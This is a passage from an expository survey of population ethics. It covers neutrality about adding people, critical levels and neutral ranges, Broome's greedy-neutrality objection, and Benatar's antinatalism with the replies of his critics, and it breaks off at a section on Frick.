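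The procedure runs into trouble when the possible children are different people. Suppose two parents and their first child have wellbeing of 4, 4 and 5. If the parents have a second child, the family could share equally, so that all four have 4, or the second child could get only 1 while the first gets 6 and the parents stay at 4. If the second child would be the same person either way, equal sharing wins the first stage by 16 to 15. Having no second child then wins the second stage, as long as outsiders count for less than a quarter. But if the second child would be a different person in each case, the unequal option survives the first stage and wins the second. It is hard to see why the second child's identity should make that option acceptable.

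### A birth in two parts

Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by dividing a birth into parts. Most people agree that we can benefit or harm someone who is going to exist. For example, a company designing a toy for one-year-olds would be wrong to use poisonous paint, even if the toy will take more than two years to reach the shops and its users have not yet been born.

Suppose a parent is thinking of having a child and staying at home to play with it, which would make the child's life better by 10. If the parent first imagines having the child without staying at home, that birth has a value of 0 under neutrality. Playing adds 10, so the child's life with play is worth 10. But if the parent had always intended to stay at home with any child, the birth already includes the play, and the same life has a value of 0 under neutrality.

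The result depends on which circumstances the parent treats as the default. If the default were neglect that made the child's life 40 points worse than the life with play, the same birth would be worth 40. Since nothing makes one set of circumstances the true default, a birth could have any value.

A defender of neutrality can refuse to add these figures together. The 10 is a comparison between two lives that the child might have, and both assume that the child exists. It shows which life would be better for the child, but not that either is better than having no child. This removes the contradiction, but the defender must then stop treating a birth as worth exactly zero. If both births were worth zero compared with having no child, neither could be better than the other.

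Grace's own remedy is a fixed standard. A birth in circumstances of a particular quality has zero value, births in happier circumstances have positive value, and births in worse ones have negative value. This gives each life a single value however a parent imagines it, but it keeps only one neutral level and gives up neutrality about all other lives. It also leaves open where the standard should be.

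### Where to put the level

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984 that the neutral level, which they called the critical level, should be the same in every world. Their formula is:

V = sum over everyone who exists of (wellbeing − c)

Here c is the critical level. Setting it at zero gives the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion. At any higher level, lives barely worth living make an outcome worse, so no number of them can be better than a population with excellent lives.

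Broome objected that every level leads to unwelcome sacrifices. If the level c is 20, a child at 60 adds 40, so it would be better for existing people to give up as much as 39 points between them to bring the child into existence. If c is 70, the same child subtracts 10, so it would be better for existing people to give up 9 points to prevent a good life. He thought the first problem was serious for any level below a very good life, and the second for any level above a modestly good one. Since a very good life is better than a modestly good one, every level has at least one of these problems.

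A level above zero also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. With c at 20, adding one person at −60 changes the total by −80, while adding 81 people at 19 changes it by −81. On this formula, it is therefore better to create the one miserable person than 81 people with lives worth living. Raising the level makes this worse. With c at 50, the person at −60 counts for −110 and someone at 40 counts for −10, so adding only 12 people at 40 is worse than adding the one miserable person.

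Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adds a problem about small differences. A long life full of great joys and terrible lows could fall just above the critical level, and one more hangnail would take it just below. A single life without the hangnail would then be better than any number of lives with it, because the first adds to the value of the world and the others subtract from it. Any number of wonderful lives would also be worse than enough lives just above the level, and any number of awful lives would be better than enough lives just below it.

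Moving the critical level only changes which of these last two results is harder to accept. With c at 50, it may not seem repugnant that a large enough population at 50.1 is better than 10 billion people at 80, since a life at 50.1 is good. But a population of awful lives is then better than a large enough population at 49.9, even though lives at 49.9 are almost as good as lives at 50.1.

### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

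Broome's proof assumes that when neither of two outcomes is better, they are equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in wartime France suggests otherwise. The student could stay with his mother, who desperately needed him, or leave to join the Free French Forces. Perhaps neither choice was better. But if they had been exactly equal, any slight improvement to one would have made it better than the other. An easier journey, for example, does not seem enough to have made leaving the better choice.

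If adding a person is incomparable with not adding that person, there can be a neutral range instead of a single neutral level. The child at 50 and the child at 70 can both be incomparable with no child, even though the child at 70 is better than the child at 50. The proof no longer works, because two things that are each incomparable with a third need not be equally good.

Blackorby and Donaldson, with Walter Bossert, turned this into a rule, following a suggestion of Parfit's. One outcome is better than another only if it has the higher V for every value of c in the neutral range. Suppose the range runs from 40 to 90. Adding a child at 50 raises V by 10 when c is 40 and lowers it by 40 when c is 90, so the outcomes with and without the child are incomparable. The range could also start at zero and have no upper limit. Adding a good life would then never make the world better or worse.

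In 1996 Broome thought this approach was the most promising, but he worried that it might be cheating. Calling two outcomes unranked avoids the contradiction without explaining what "unranked" means or how anyone should choose between them. He illustrated the worry with two people at wellbeing level 1 who could be joined by two more, one at 3 and one at −1. Adding the first newcomer is neutral and adding the second is bad, so adding both ought to be bad. But if the neutral range starts at zero and has no upper limit, adding both is neither better nor worse than adding nobody.

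Donaldson answered that the intuition may be wrong. If the two newcomers had 1 each, each addition would be neutral, so adding both surely should not make the world worse. But a pair at 3 and −1 has the same total as a pair at 1 and 1. If outcomes with the same people are equally good whenever their totals are equal, we cannot say that adding one pair is bad and adding the other is not. People who give extra weight to misery would reject that assumption, and could say that only the pair at 3 and −1 makes the world worse.

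### How a neutral addition can cancel a harm

By 2005 Broome had changed his mind and concluded that neutrality had to go, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. The table puts figures to his main example, in which an extra woman may exist and a man may live for 80 years or only 60:

| Outcome | Man's wellbeing | Woman's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | does not exist |
| B | 80 | 50 |
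| C | 60 | 80 |

Suppose again that the neutral range is 40 to 90. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a woman whose wellbeing is within the range. C is better than B, because the woman gains 30 and the man loses only 20, and the worse-off person in C has more than the worse-off person in B. So C is not worse than A. If it were, B would also be worse than A, because B is worse than C.

Yet going from A to C seriously harms the man and makes a supposedly neutral addition, and a bad change combined with a neutral one should be bad. Going from C to A is likewise not an improvement, even though it gives the man 20 more years and removes a woman whose existence was supposed to be neutral. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out good and bad effects on other people.

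Adding more people can cancel larger losses or gains. If the neutral range is 40 to 90, each added life at 60 can cancel a loss to others of up to 20 points, or a gain of up to 30. Ten million such lives could cancel a loss of almost 200 million points, about the total lifetime wellbeing of 2.5 million people at 80.

This is why Broome thought that a neutral range would make even global warming neutral. He expected warming to kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change who has children, through those deaths and through mass migration. He did not predict whether the population would rise or fall. Either way, a difference in one generation affects the next, so warming is likely to make a very large difference to how many people ever live. Warming would then probably be neither better nor worse than no warming, despite the deaths. Even a change in taxes affects how many children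 people have, so working out its costs and benefits would be pointless, which Broome found absurd.

Whether warming is bad overall depends on the width of the neutral range as well as the size of the population change. If the range were very narrow, the deaths could still count as bad overall, but neutrality would lose most of its appeal.

Rejecting neutrality does not make these decisions easier. If extra lives have positive or negative value, that value could easily outweigh a policy's other effects, and Broome admitted that nobody knew how to measure it. He considered discounting future wellbeing, which would give distant descendants less weight. But a discount rate large enough to help would imply that the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars were far worse than the millions in the Second World War, simply because they happened earlier. If people instead discount from their own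 point in time, they may do what is best by their present standards and later have reason to undo it.

Broome's argument is compatible with neutrality in the normative sense. Even if another child would make the world better, a couple might have no responsibility to have one, and governments might have no responsibility for the size of the population.

### Whether neutrality should be greedy

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that Broome's objection uses "neutral" in two senses. In the stronger sense, a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly as it was, so adding it to a harm should leave the harm intact. In the weaker sense, a neutral change makes the world neither better nor worse. On the incomparability view, adding a person is neutral only in the weaker sense. The world with the woman is not equal in value to the world without her, so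 we have no reason to assume that her existence makes no difference when something else also changes.

In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash likewise separates the core intuition, that there is a neutral range, from the further claim that neutral additions cannot cancel anything. He notes that Johann Frick also rejects this claim in a 2017 article on the survival of humanity.

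These replies show that a greedy neutrality is consistent, but they do not answer Broome's practical complaint. Economists and governments who leave population effects out of their calculations assume that including them would not change the answer, which is true only if neutrality holds in the stronger sense. Anyone who adopts the weaker sense still has to estimate the effect on population, because a large effect could make an otherwise bad policy not worse than the alternative.

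Rabinowicz asks whether Broome's own theory handles global warming any better. Broome settled on a single neutral level whose exact position is vague. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam and Eve could live alone at wellbeing levels of 30 and 40, or at 3 each alongside a hundred other people who also have 3. If the neutral level is 1, the small world is worth 29 + 39 = 68 and the large one 102 × 2 = 204, so the large world is better. If the neutral level is 3, the small world is worth 27 + 37 = 64 and the large one 0, so the small world is better. When the vague level could be made precise as either 1 or 3, there is no fact about whether the large world is worse. A vague level can therefore absorb the harms of global warming just as a neutral range can.

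Broome accepts this, but points out that he does not describe the extra lives as neutral, so his theory does not have to explain how something neutral can cancel a harm. That is a fair answer to the objection about meaning, but he agrees that deciding what to do about global warming is equally difficult on either view.

Broome had another argument for preferring vagueness. The top of a neutral range would surely have a blurred edge. For a life near that edge, it would be unclear whether adding it made the world better, but clear that adding it did not make the world worse. Broome held that this was impossible, because if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz answers with a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is a better speaker,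 and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other is not.

### What makes two populations incomparable

Broome also complained that incomparability looked like a fudge. The student's dilemma involves two different values, love of a parent and love of a country, whereas adding a person seems to involve only one, the value of people's lives, if such lives have value at all.

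Rabinowicz's explanation starts from the idea that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if people may prefer either. For populations, a reasonable person may adopt the ranking given by any level in the neutral range. Someone who thinks a life must exceed 50 to improve the world will prefer C to A, because C is then worth 10 + 30 = 40 and A only 30. Someone who sets the level at 70 will prefer A to C, because A is then worth 10 and C is worth −10 + 10 = 0. If both preferences are permissible, A and C are on a par.

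In reply, Broome said that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste but not in morality. Rabinowicz thinks that insisting on a single permissible ranking would be dogmatic. Their disagreement is partly about whether population size is a matter of taste or of morality. Someone who agrees with Narveson that it is a matter of taste will find Rabinowicz's account natural. But anyone who thinks morality settles how good it is for the world to contain more people will want to know why morality settles only a range, and the existence of several reasonable attitudes does not explain this.

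Qizilbash examines another version, on which things on a par are roughly equal. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian one may be on a par, with neither better than the other. Making the French meal slightly better need not change that, but making it much better would. On this version, the neutral range consists of merely satisfactory lives, while adding a flourishing life makes the world better and adding a miserable one makes it worse.

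The obvious objection is that this makes the range narrow, since any significant improvement in the new person's life would take that life out of it. Broome thinks most people would be neutral about a much wider variety of lives. Qizilbash replies that an improvement could be significant for the person without being significant for the value of the world, so a flourishing life might still fall within the range. He is more reluctant to extend the range downwards, because adding miserable people seems bad.

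Qizilbash also recalls an earlier, tentative proposal to limit greediness, which holds that if adding people is on a par with leaving things as they are, it cannot justify a significant sacrifice of other values. That would stop extra lives from cancelling the deaths caused by global warming. But a narrow range does not achieve this by itself if small effects add up. With a range from 55 to 65, each extra life at 60 could still cancel nearly 5 points of loss, and ten million such lives could cancel nearly 50 million. The proposal needs a separate reason why many small effects should not combine.

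### Lives with very little in them

Thornley strengthens the greediness objection by considering lives that contain nothing good or bad, such as a short life of dreamless sleep. If these blank lives fall inside a neutral range, adding enough of them to any population of wonderful lives makes it no better than a population of awful lives.

Moving the range does not help. A range covers more than one level, so it must include either some lives with a little happiness and nothing bad, or some with a little suffering and nothing good. In the first case, a world of only wonderful and slightly happy lives may be no better than a world of misery. In the second, a world of awful lives, with enough slightly unhappy ones added, may be no worse than a world of wonderful lives.

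Thornley's alternative is to look for incomparability inside lives. Imagine a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly. Eating both may be neither better nor worse for the child than eating neither, and taking away one pea may not settle it. Thornley concludes that there is no precise rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. In the simplest version of the theory, the value of a life is:

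value = r × happiness − (1 − r) × suffering

One life is better than another only if it has the higher value for every acceptable r, and populations are compared by adding up the values of their lives. Suppose r may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows what happens when we add different lives to the world:

| Happiness | Suffering | Value at r = 0.4 | Value at r = 0.6 | Effect of adding the life |
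|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | exactly nothing |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | better |
| 8 | 7 | −1 | 2 | neither better nor worse |
| 9 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | better |

Blank lives now cancel nothing, because their value is zero at every rate. A life with some happiness and no suffering always improves the world, so it cannot cancel anything good. Only lives with something good in them can make up for harm, which seems right. The theory also treats hangnails more sensibly. Adding a life with 6 units of suffering makes the world worse if the life has 4 or fewer units of happiness, and better if it has 9 or more. A hangnail is far too small to change a life from one that improves the world to one that worsens it.

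One drawback of the theory is that adding enough lives that contain nothing but a brief pleasure would be better than adding any number of wonderful ones, which is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley suggests picturing each of these lives as dreamless sleep interrupted by the pleasure of one sweet, rather than as a drab human life, since a human being living on potatoes and background music would get bored, and boredom is bad. This makes the conclusion less depressing, but not obviously less strange. The theory also implies that a life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is good, and that a life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering is neither good nor bad, but that the first is not better than the second.

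On Thornley's theory, any life that is good for the person who lives it makes the world better, so the theory does not support neutrality about good lives. The only births that make the world neither better nor worse are those of people whose lives are neither good nor bad for them. Rabinowicz suggests that anyone troubled by the Sadistic Conclusion could fall back on a similar view, in which a range of lives are neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. On both proposals, having a child can be neutral only if the child's life is not good for the child.

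### Tossing a coin

A newer argument aims at incomparability in general, whether between lives or between populations of different sizes. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, compare lotteries that give each person the same chance of existing. Suppose that adding a person at 60 is incomparable with not adding that person, and that a fair coin will decide whether Mia and Leo exist:

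| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Mia at 60, no Leo | Leo at 60, no Mia |
| Second lottery | Mia at 61, Leo at 60 | neither exists |

The first lottery is certain to produce one person, and the second produces two people or nobody. If populations of different sizes are incomparable in cases like this, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first. It seems to follow that the second lottery is not better. This step relies on the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Tarsney and colleagues call this principle Negative Dominance.

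But the second lottery looks better when we consider each person separately. Mia and Leo each have a 50% chance of existing in either lottery. Leo's life would be equally good in both, and Mia's would be slightly better in the second. Their principle of Personal Good is that a lottery is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's unchanged. It applies only when nobody's chance of existing changes, so it doesn't require comparing existing with never existing. Someone who agrees with Narveson that nobody gains by being born can still accept it.

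Together, the two principles imply that the second lottery both is and is not better. So if both principles are true, adding a person at 60 must be comparable with not adding that person. The argument requires only a small improvement, like Mia's extra point, that leaves the populations incomparable, and defenders of a neutral range already accept that such improvements exist.

A defender could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians do. These egalitarians may prefer a lottery that guarantees equality to one that gives everyone slightly better prospects but is certain to leave some people worse off than others. It is also unclear whether a chance of a better life is good for someone if that life never happens. But neither reason concerns incomparability.

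Rejecting Negative Dominance is more promising. On any neutral level below 61, the outcome with both people is better than either outcome of the first lottery. On any level above 60, the outcome with nobody is better than either of them. Every level is below 61, above 60, or both, so on every level the second lottery has an outcome better than anything the first can produce, but no single outcome is better on every level in the range.

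Tarsney and colleagues suggest that we should perhaps require only this weaker fact. Their revised principle is that one lottery can be better than another only if, on every acceptable complete ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. This principle is especially natural for Broome, who thinks there is one neutral level but that its position is vague. It also suits Rabinowicz, whose neutral range comes from a set of permissible rankings. Someone who thinks that existence and non-existence cannot be ranked on any acceptable view has less reason to adopt it.

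Giving up the original principle would still be a loss, since it is hard to see how a lottery could be better when none of its outcomes is better. But Tarsney and colleagues show that the two principles conflict even without incomparability, when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes and there is no limit on how many people it might create. In their example, one lottery gives every possible person better prospects but is certain to produce a negative total of wellbeing, while the other is certain to produce a positive total. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, and a defender of a neutral range can argue that the case of Mia and Leo is another exception.

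## From 2006: the claim that every birth is a harm

A high critical level implies that some good lives make the world worse. The South African philosopher David Benatar (2006) went much further in *Better Never to Have Been*. He argued that coming into existence is always a serious harm to the person created, and that having children is always wrong. He also thinks it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out as a result.

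Antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong. The thought behind it is ancient. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, Häyry and Sukenick (2024) recall the Greek myth of Silenus, who told King Midas that the best thing for anyone is not to be born.

### Four claims about pain and pleasure

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, restates the four claims behind his best-known argument:

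1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. A lack of pain is good, even when nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. A lack of pleasure is not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it.

Pain and pleasure stand here for all harms and benefits. In the last two claims, "good" means better than the pain the person would have had, and "not bad" means no worse than the pleasure the person would have had.

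Suppose a woman's life would contain 100 units of pleasure and 40 of pain, giving her a lifetime wellbeing of 60. Benatar's comparison runs:

| | She exists | She never exists | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 40 units, bad | none, good | never existing |
| Pleasure | 100 units, good | none, not bad | neither |

Never existing has one advantage and existing has none, so Benatar concludes that never existing is better. The amounts of pleasure and pain in a life make no difference to this result. David Boonin, one of Benatar's critics, imagines a Lucky Child who would have 1 million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Benatar thinks creating even this child would be a harm.

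Better circumstances can therefore make a birth less bad but never good. The verdict also doesn't depend on who else exists or what the alternatives are, so Benatar's view of births is not contextualist. Piller (2022) explains in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism* that the verdict holds whatever a person's effects on others. Benatar can agree that a child brings joy to parents and grandparents.

The only exception is a life with no pain. Campbell Brown quotes Benatar's statement that such a life "is neither a harm nor a benefit", and argues that the view has dubious implications. By the reasoning of Broome's proof about neutral levels, painless lives cannot all be exactly as good as never existing, since some are better than others. The view also implies that a painless life with one brief pleasure is exactly as good as never existing, while the Lucky Child's life is worse than never existing, so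 the painless life would be better than the Lucky Child's. Benatar could avoid these results only by denying that such comparisons are transitive.

The argument also concerns what is better for the woman, and leaves open whether the world is better with her in it. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, points out that someone could accept Benatar's conclusion and still think that her happy life improves the world. Benatar replies by imagining shmersons, creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He finds it bizarre to think that the world is worse because they do not exist. The example works partly because the pleasure is silly. Someone who prefers a populated universe to an empty one may feel differently about the absence of creatures who would have had friendship and music.

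### Whether missing pleasure is bad

The simplest objection is that Benatar should treat missing pleasure the same way as missing pain. In *Against Anti-natalism*, Richard Chappell parodies the argument with the claim that there is no reason to avoid creating a miserable child, because a child who never exists can't benefit from the absence of misery. Almost everyone would reject this claim, and Chappell sees no principled reason to accept the matching one about happiness.

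Benatar replies that his four claims explain several judgements that many people already make. Besides the procreation asymmetry, he lists these:

- It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having a child for that reason.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it. Nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they did not.
- People are sad about suffering in distant places, but do not mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

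If missing pleasure were bad in the way missing pain is good, these judgements would all be mistaken. But fewer people may share them than Benatar assumes. In Spears's survey, nearly three quarters of participants thought a child's future happiness was relevant to whether a couple should have it. When the philosopher David Spurrett raised a similar doubt, Benatar answered that people who have thought seriously about the subject mostly accept the procreation asymmetry. That is a weaker basis for the argument, since supporters of the total view have also thought seriously about the subject.

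Other critics accept the judgements but explain them differently. Elizabeth Harman suggests that reasons to avoid causing suffering are stronger than reasons to cause happiness. Draper objects that this does not explain why giving an existing person decades of extra happiness seems so much more important than creating a new person who would enjoy decades of happiness.

Rivka Weinberg appeals instead to the fact that only people who exist at some time have interests. Creating a miserable child sets back somebody's interests, while failing to create a happy child does not. Benatar replies that Weinberg considers only what happens when people do the wrong thing. Creating a happy child serves somebody's interests, while avoiding creating a miserable one does not. If those outcomes counted instead, there would be a duty to create happy children but no duty to avoid creating miserable ones.

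Benatar illustrates his fourth claim with two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick but gives him no advantage over Healthy, who loses nothing by lacking it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is valuable only as a means to health, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar says the comparison still works because nobody is deprived in either case. The example shows that a missing good can be harmless when it would have served no purpose, but this hardly settles whether a missing pleasure is harmless.

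### Comparing by different standards

Draper accepts all four claims but denies that the conclusion follows. Draper holds that the woman's pain would be bad unconditionally, but that her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. The standards for comparing the two outcomes therefore depend on which one is actual. If she exists, both her pleasure and her pain count, and her life is better than never existing by 100 − 40 = 60. If she never exists, only the pain counts, and her life would be worse than never existing by 40.

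Benatar's conclusion follows if people use only the standards that apply in both cases, which means counting only the pain. Draper proposes using each set of standards in full and calling one outcome better only if both sets agree. Here they disagree, so existing and never existing are incomparable. With 40 units of pleasure and 100 of pain, existing would score −60 on one set and −100 on the other, so never existing would be better on both. With this method, one can condemn the creation of miserable people without condemning every birth.

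Draper prefers this method because it fits the common belief that people with very good lives would not have been better off never existing. Benatar rejects that belief, so it gives him no reason to change methods. But his four claims are compatible with either method, and without a further argument for his own method, they do not establish that every birth is a harm.

### How good people's lives are

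The four claims do not show how great the harm is. Benatar argues separately that most lives are much worse than people think. He says three psychological tendencies distort people's judgements of their own lives. People are biased towards optimism and remember good experiences more readily than bad ones. They adapt to misfortune, so their ratings of their lives recover even if their situation does not. They also compare themselves with others, so they overlook hardships that everyone shares.

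*Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) summarises Benatar's list of the harms people overlook, which runs from daily hunger, tiredness and itches to grief, anxiety and disease. Some of these harms are both serious and common. Benatar cites a report that more than 116 million Americans have pain lasting from weeks to years.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that most people say they are happy, and that they report more happiness in the countries where one would expect it. Recent survey figures fit this pattern. The surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Finns gave an average rating of 7.764, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World* (2026). Afghans gave an average of 1.446, the lowest of 147 countries, according to Particle.news' *World Happiness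 Report 2026* (2026).

Such answers are useful for comparing places and times, but Benatar points out that they cannot rule out an error that everybody makes. If people everywhere rated their lives three points too high, Finland would still come first. The ladder also has no rung marked as the point where life becomes worth living, so even accurate answers would not show how many lives are good.

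The answers place some limits on Benatar's explanation. He was surprised by how much happiness people report even in the worst conditions, but the Afghan figure is very low. Adaptation also does not always bring ratings back up. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), life evaluations among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by almost one point in a decade.

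Evidence of bias shows only that people rate their lives too highly, and a life can be less good than the person living it believes and still be good. To argue that lives are bad, Benatar measures them against a perfect life, with no illness, suffering or death within a century. Brooke Trisel thinks this standard is inappropriate because no human being could meet it. Benatar compares it to marking an essay out of 100, which does not require any student to get full marks. But nobody can work out from a mark of 60 where the pass mark should be. Benatar suggests that only a perfect life is not a harm to the person who has it, which brings the argument back to his four claims.

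Benatar denies that people already alive would generally be better off dead. Living people have an interest in continuing to live, so he thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Leak argues that this is hard to reconcile with Benatar's claim that most lives are very bad, because death deprives someone of a good future only if that future would have been good overall. Benatar allows that thinking well of one's life makes it somewhat better, but Leak doubts that this could make most lives good overall if they are as bad as Benatar says. Leak does not decide whether they are. Someone confident that death usually takes away something good can argue in the other direction, that Benatar is wrong about most lives.

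### Giving suffering more weight

Some antinatalists also find these arguments unpersuasive. Häyry and Sukenick call the one about pain and pleasure "incomprehensible" and the one about the quality of life "unconvincing". A more moderate way to take suffering seriously is to count it for more than happiness:

value of a life = happiness − k × suffering

Symmetrical weighing sets k at 1, so the woman with 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering has a life worth 60. If k is 2, her life is worth 20, and if k is 3, it is worth −20. Unlike Benatar's verdict, this result can change with her circumstances. If better medicine reduced her suffering to 20, her life would be worth 40 even with k at 3. Only the extreme view that no happiness can make up for any suffering implies that every life containing pain is bad.

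In *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, Rozas (2021) defends asymmetrical weighing with two cases. In the first, a couple would be slightly worse off with a child who would be happy, and most people think they need not have it. In the second, a couple would gain more happiness from having a child than the child would suffer in a short and wretched life, and most people think they should not have it. If the parents would gain 100 and the child would suffer 60, the birth adds 40 on symmetrical weighing but subtracts 20 if suffering counts double (k = 2).

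The result depends on the size of the parents' gain. If they gained 150, the birth would be an improvement again, even with k at 2. A moderate weight also leaves the happy child's birth an improvement if it causes little suffering. Rozas answers that in the real world the birth would probably cause more suffering than the child's happiness could make up for, but that empirical claim needs its own evidence.

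The surveys by Caviola and colleagues suggest that many people give unhappiness modestly more weight than happiness. When the two were equally intense, participants on average required about 60% of people to be happy, which corresponds to a k of about 1.5. The most common answer, however, implies almost equal weights.

### Taking a risk on a child's behalf

Another objection to having children is that a child cannot consent to being born. Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, defends a version on which it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent unless this spares them something worse. A rescuer may break an unconscious driver's arm to pull the driver from a burning car, but nobody may break a sleeping stranger's arm to give the stranger a fortune. Life always includes some serious harm, and creating a child does not save that child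 from anything worse.

This objection is about what parents may do, and a birth could be good in itself and still be wrong for this reason. *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* (Magnusson, 2022) likewise considers an argument from the risk of catastrophic harm that does not assume existence is always worse than never existing.

One reply is that somebody else can consent for the child. Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, notes that doctors normally ask parents for consent when a child needs treatment, and suggests that parents might also consent to the child's existence. Chappell compares parents to paramedics who stitch up an unconscious patient, presuming that the patient will later be grateful. But the paramedics prevent a greater harm, as doctors usually do, so Magnusson's principle already permits the treatment.

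Skiing lessons are a better test. Parents may let a child ski for fun, even though the child could be badly hurt and would be safe at home. This suggests that parents may sometimes expose a child to a risk of serious harm solely for a benefit. An antinatalist can answer that a child kept at home would miss out, whereas a child who never exists would not. That answer depends on Benatar's fourth claim, so the consent argument may depend more on his reasoning than it first appears to.

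Weinberg thinks that having children is often permissible, but that parents need to justify the risk. Her 2016 book *The Risk of a Lifetime* proposes two principles, which Jensen summarizes in a review of the same name. First, people may have a child only if they want and intend to raise, love and nurture it. Second, they may impose a risk on the child only if it would not be irrational for them to accept that risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children under the same conditions. They must assume that they will exist either way, so they cannot accept a terrible risk merely because the alternative is never existing.

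Under the second principle, whether people may have a child depends on their circumstances. Weinberg thinks it rules out having a child at significant risk of Tay-Sachs disease, which is fatal in early childhood, but allows a risk of colour-blindness or of depression, which is often treatable. Because being a parent is such a great good in their lives, a very poor couple is probably permitted to have one or two children, but not six.

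These verdicts do not require the value of a birth to vary. Weinberg regards existence as a condition for having benefits or harms, not as a benefit or harm itself. The cases differ in whether parents may impose the risk. Jensen's main complaint is that the principles set no threshold for unacceptable risk. If a 25% chance of inheriting a serious disease is unacceptable, they give no way to decide whether 5% is acceptable.

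## From 2014: reasons that hold only once a person exists

In his 2014 Harvard dissertation and a 2020 paper, Frick defended the procreation asymmetry with an idea similar to Weinberg's. He holds that we have reason to make a person's life go well only if that person exists. Narveson had already stated the duty to relieve suffering as a conditional, but he could not explain why the mother in the non-identity problem should wait. Frick wanted one theory to explain both the asymmetry and why she should wait.

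### Wellbeing as something to produce

On the total view, there is as much reason to add 60 points of wellbeing by creating a new person as by helping an existing one. Philosophers often tried to avoid this conclusion by restricting whose wellbeing counts, but Frick argues that such restrictions fail. If only people alive now count, a couple has no reason, for the child's sake, to avoid having a miserable child. If only people who will actually exist count, which act is right can depend on which act somebody performs.

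Frick imagines an agent who must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50. If only the person created counts, then whichever one the agent creates, it would have been right to create the other. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue more generally in *The Parent Trap* that choice-dependent theories of this kind fail to deliver the asymmetry.

Frick thinks these theories share the total view's mistaken assumption that wellbeing is something to produce. On that assumption, making existing people happier and creating more happy people are two ways of doing the same thing. He points out that nobody thinks about justice this way. People have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create new people so that they could treat one another justly too. He thinks the same is true of freedom, honesty and keeping promises.

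### The "if" in a promise

Frick develops Narveson's comparison with promises. Suppose Tom is wondering whether to promise a neighbour that he will walk her dog tomorrow. The fact that he would keep the promise gives him no reason to make it, but if he knows he will be away, he has a reason not to make it. Frick finds the same pattern outside morality. A climber needs a working oxygen mask on Everest, so lacking one is a reason not to climb, but owning one is no reason to climb.

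For children, Frick's principle is:

I have reason to ensure that (if I create a person, that person's life is worth living).

The position of the brackets matters. Suppose the principle were instead "if I create a person, I have reason to make that person's life worth living". The reason would then arise only after I had created the person, too late to count against creating someone whose life nobody could make good. In Frick's version the reason exists beforehand and applies to the whole conditional inside the brackets. There are three possible results:

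| Result | Is the conditional true? |
|---|---|
| No child | yes |
| A child whose life is worth living | yes |
| A child whose life is not worth living | no |

Frick still has to get from a reason about the whole conditional to a reason about having a child. Logic alone does not allow this step. It is necessarily true that if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass, but when a glass happens to contain water, it does not follow that the glass necessarily contains something. So Frick adds two rules, following the philosopher Patricia Greenspan:

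1. If I can no longer make the first half of the conditional false, I have reason to make the second half true.
2. If I cannot make the second half true, I have reason to keep the first half false.

A couple whose child would have an incurable disease and a wretched life cannot make the second half of the conditional true, so by rule 2 they have reason not to have the child. If a couple's child would have a wellbeing of 60, the conditional is true whether or not they have the child, so it gives them no reason to prefer either. Once they have had the child, rule 1 gives them a reason to make its life go well.

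Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, notices a gap in rule 2. Some parents could give a child a good life but foreseeably will not, perhaps because they will neglect it. Under the asymmetry, having the child should be wrong in this case too, but rule 2 covers only lives that nobody can make good.

Frick admits that his conditional already treats the two cases differently, because making it false counts against an act while making it true does not count in favour. To avoid assuming what he wants to prove, he first argues separately that a child's happiness is no reason to have the child:

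1. People's wellbeing matters because people matter.
2. A person matters because of what the person is like, for example because the person can have reasons and choose goals.
3. Someone who never exists has no such characteristics.
4. So if a couple never have a happy child, the absence of that child's happiness is not a matter of moral concern.
5. If the child's happiness had been a reason to have the child, its absence would be a matter of moral concern. So it was not a reason.

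### The happier of two children

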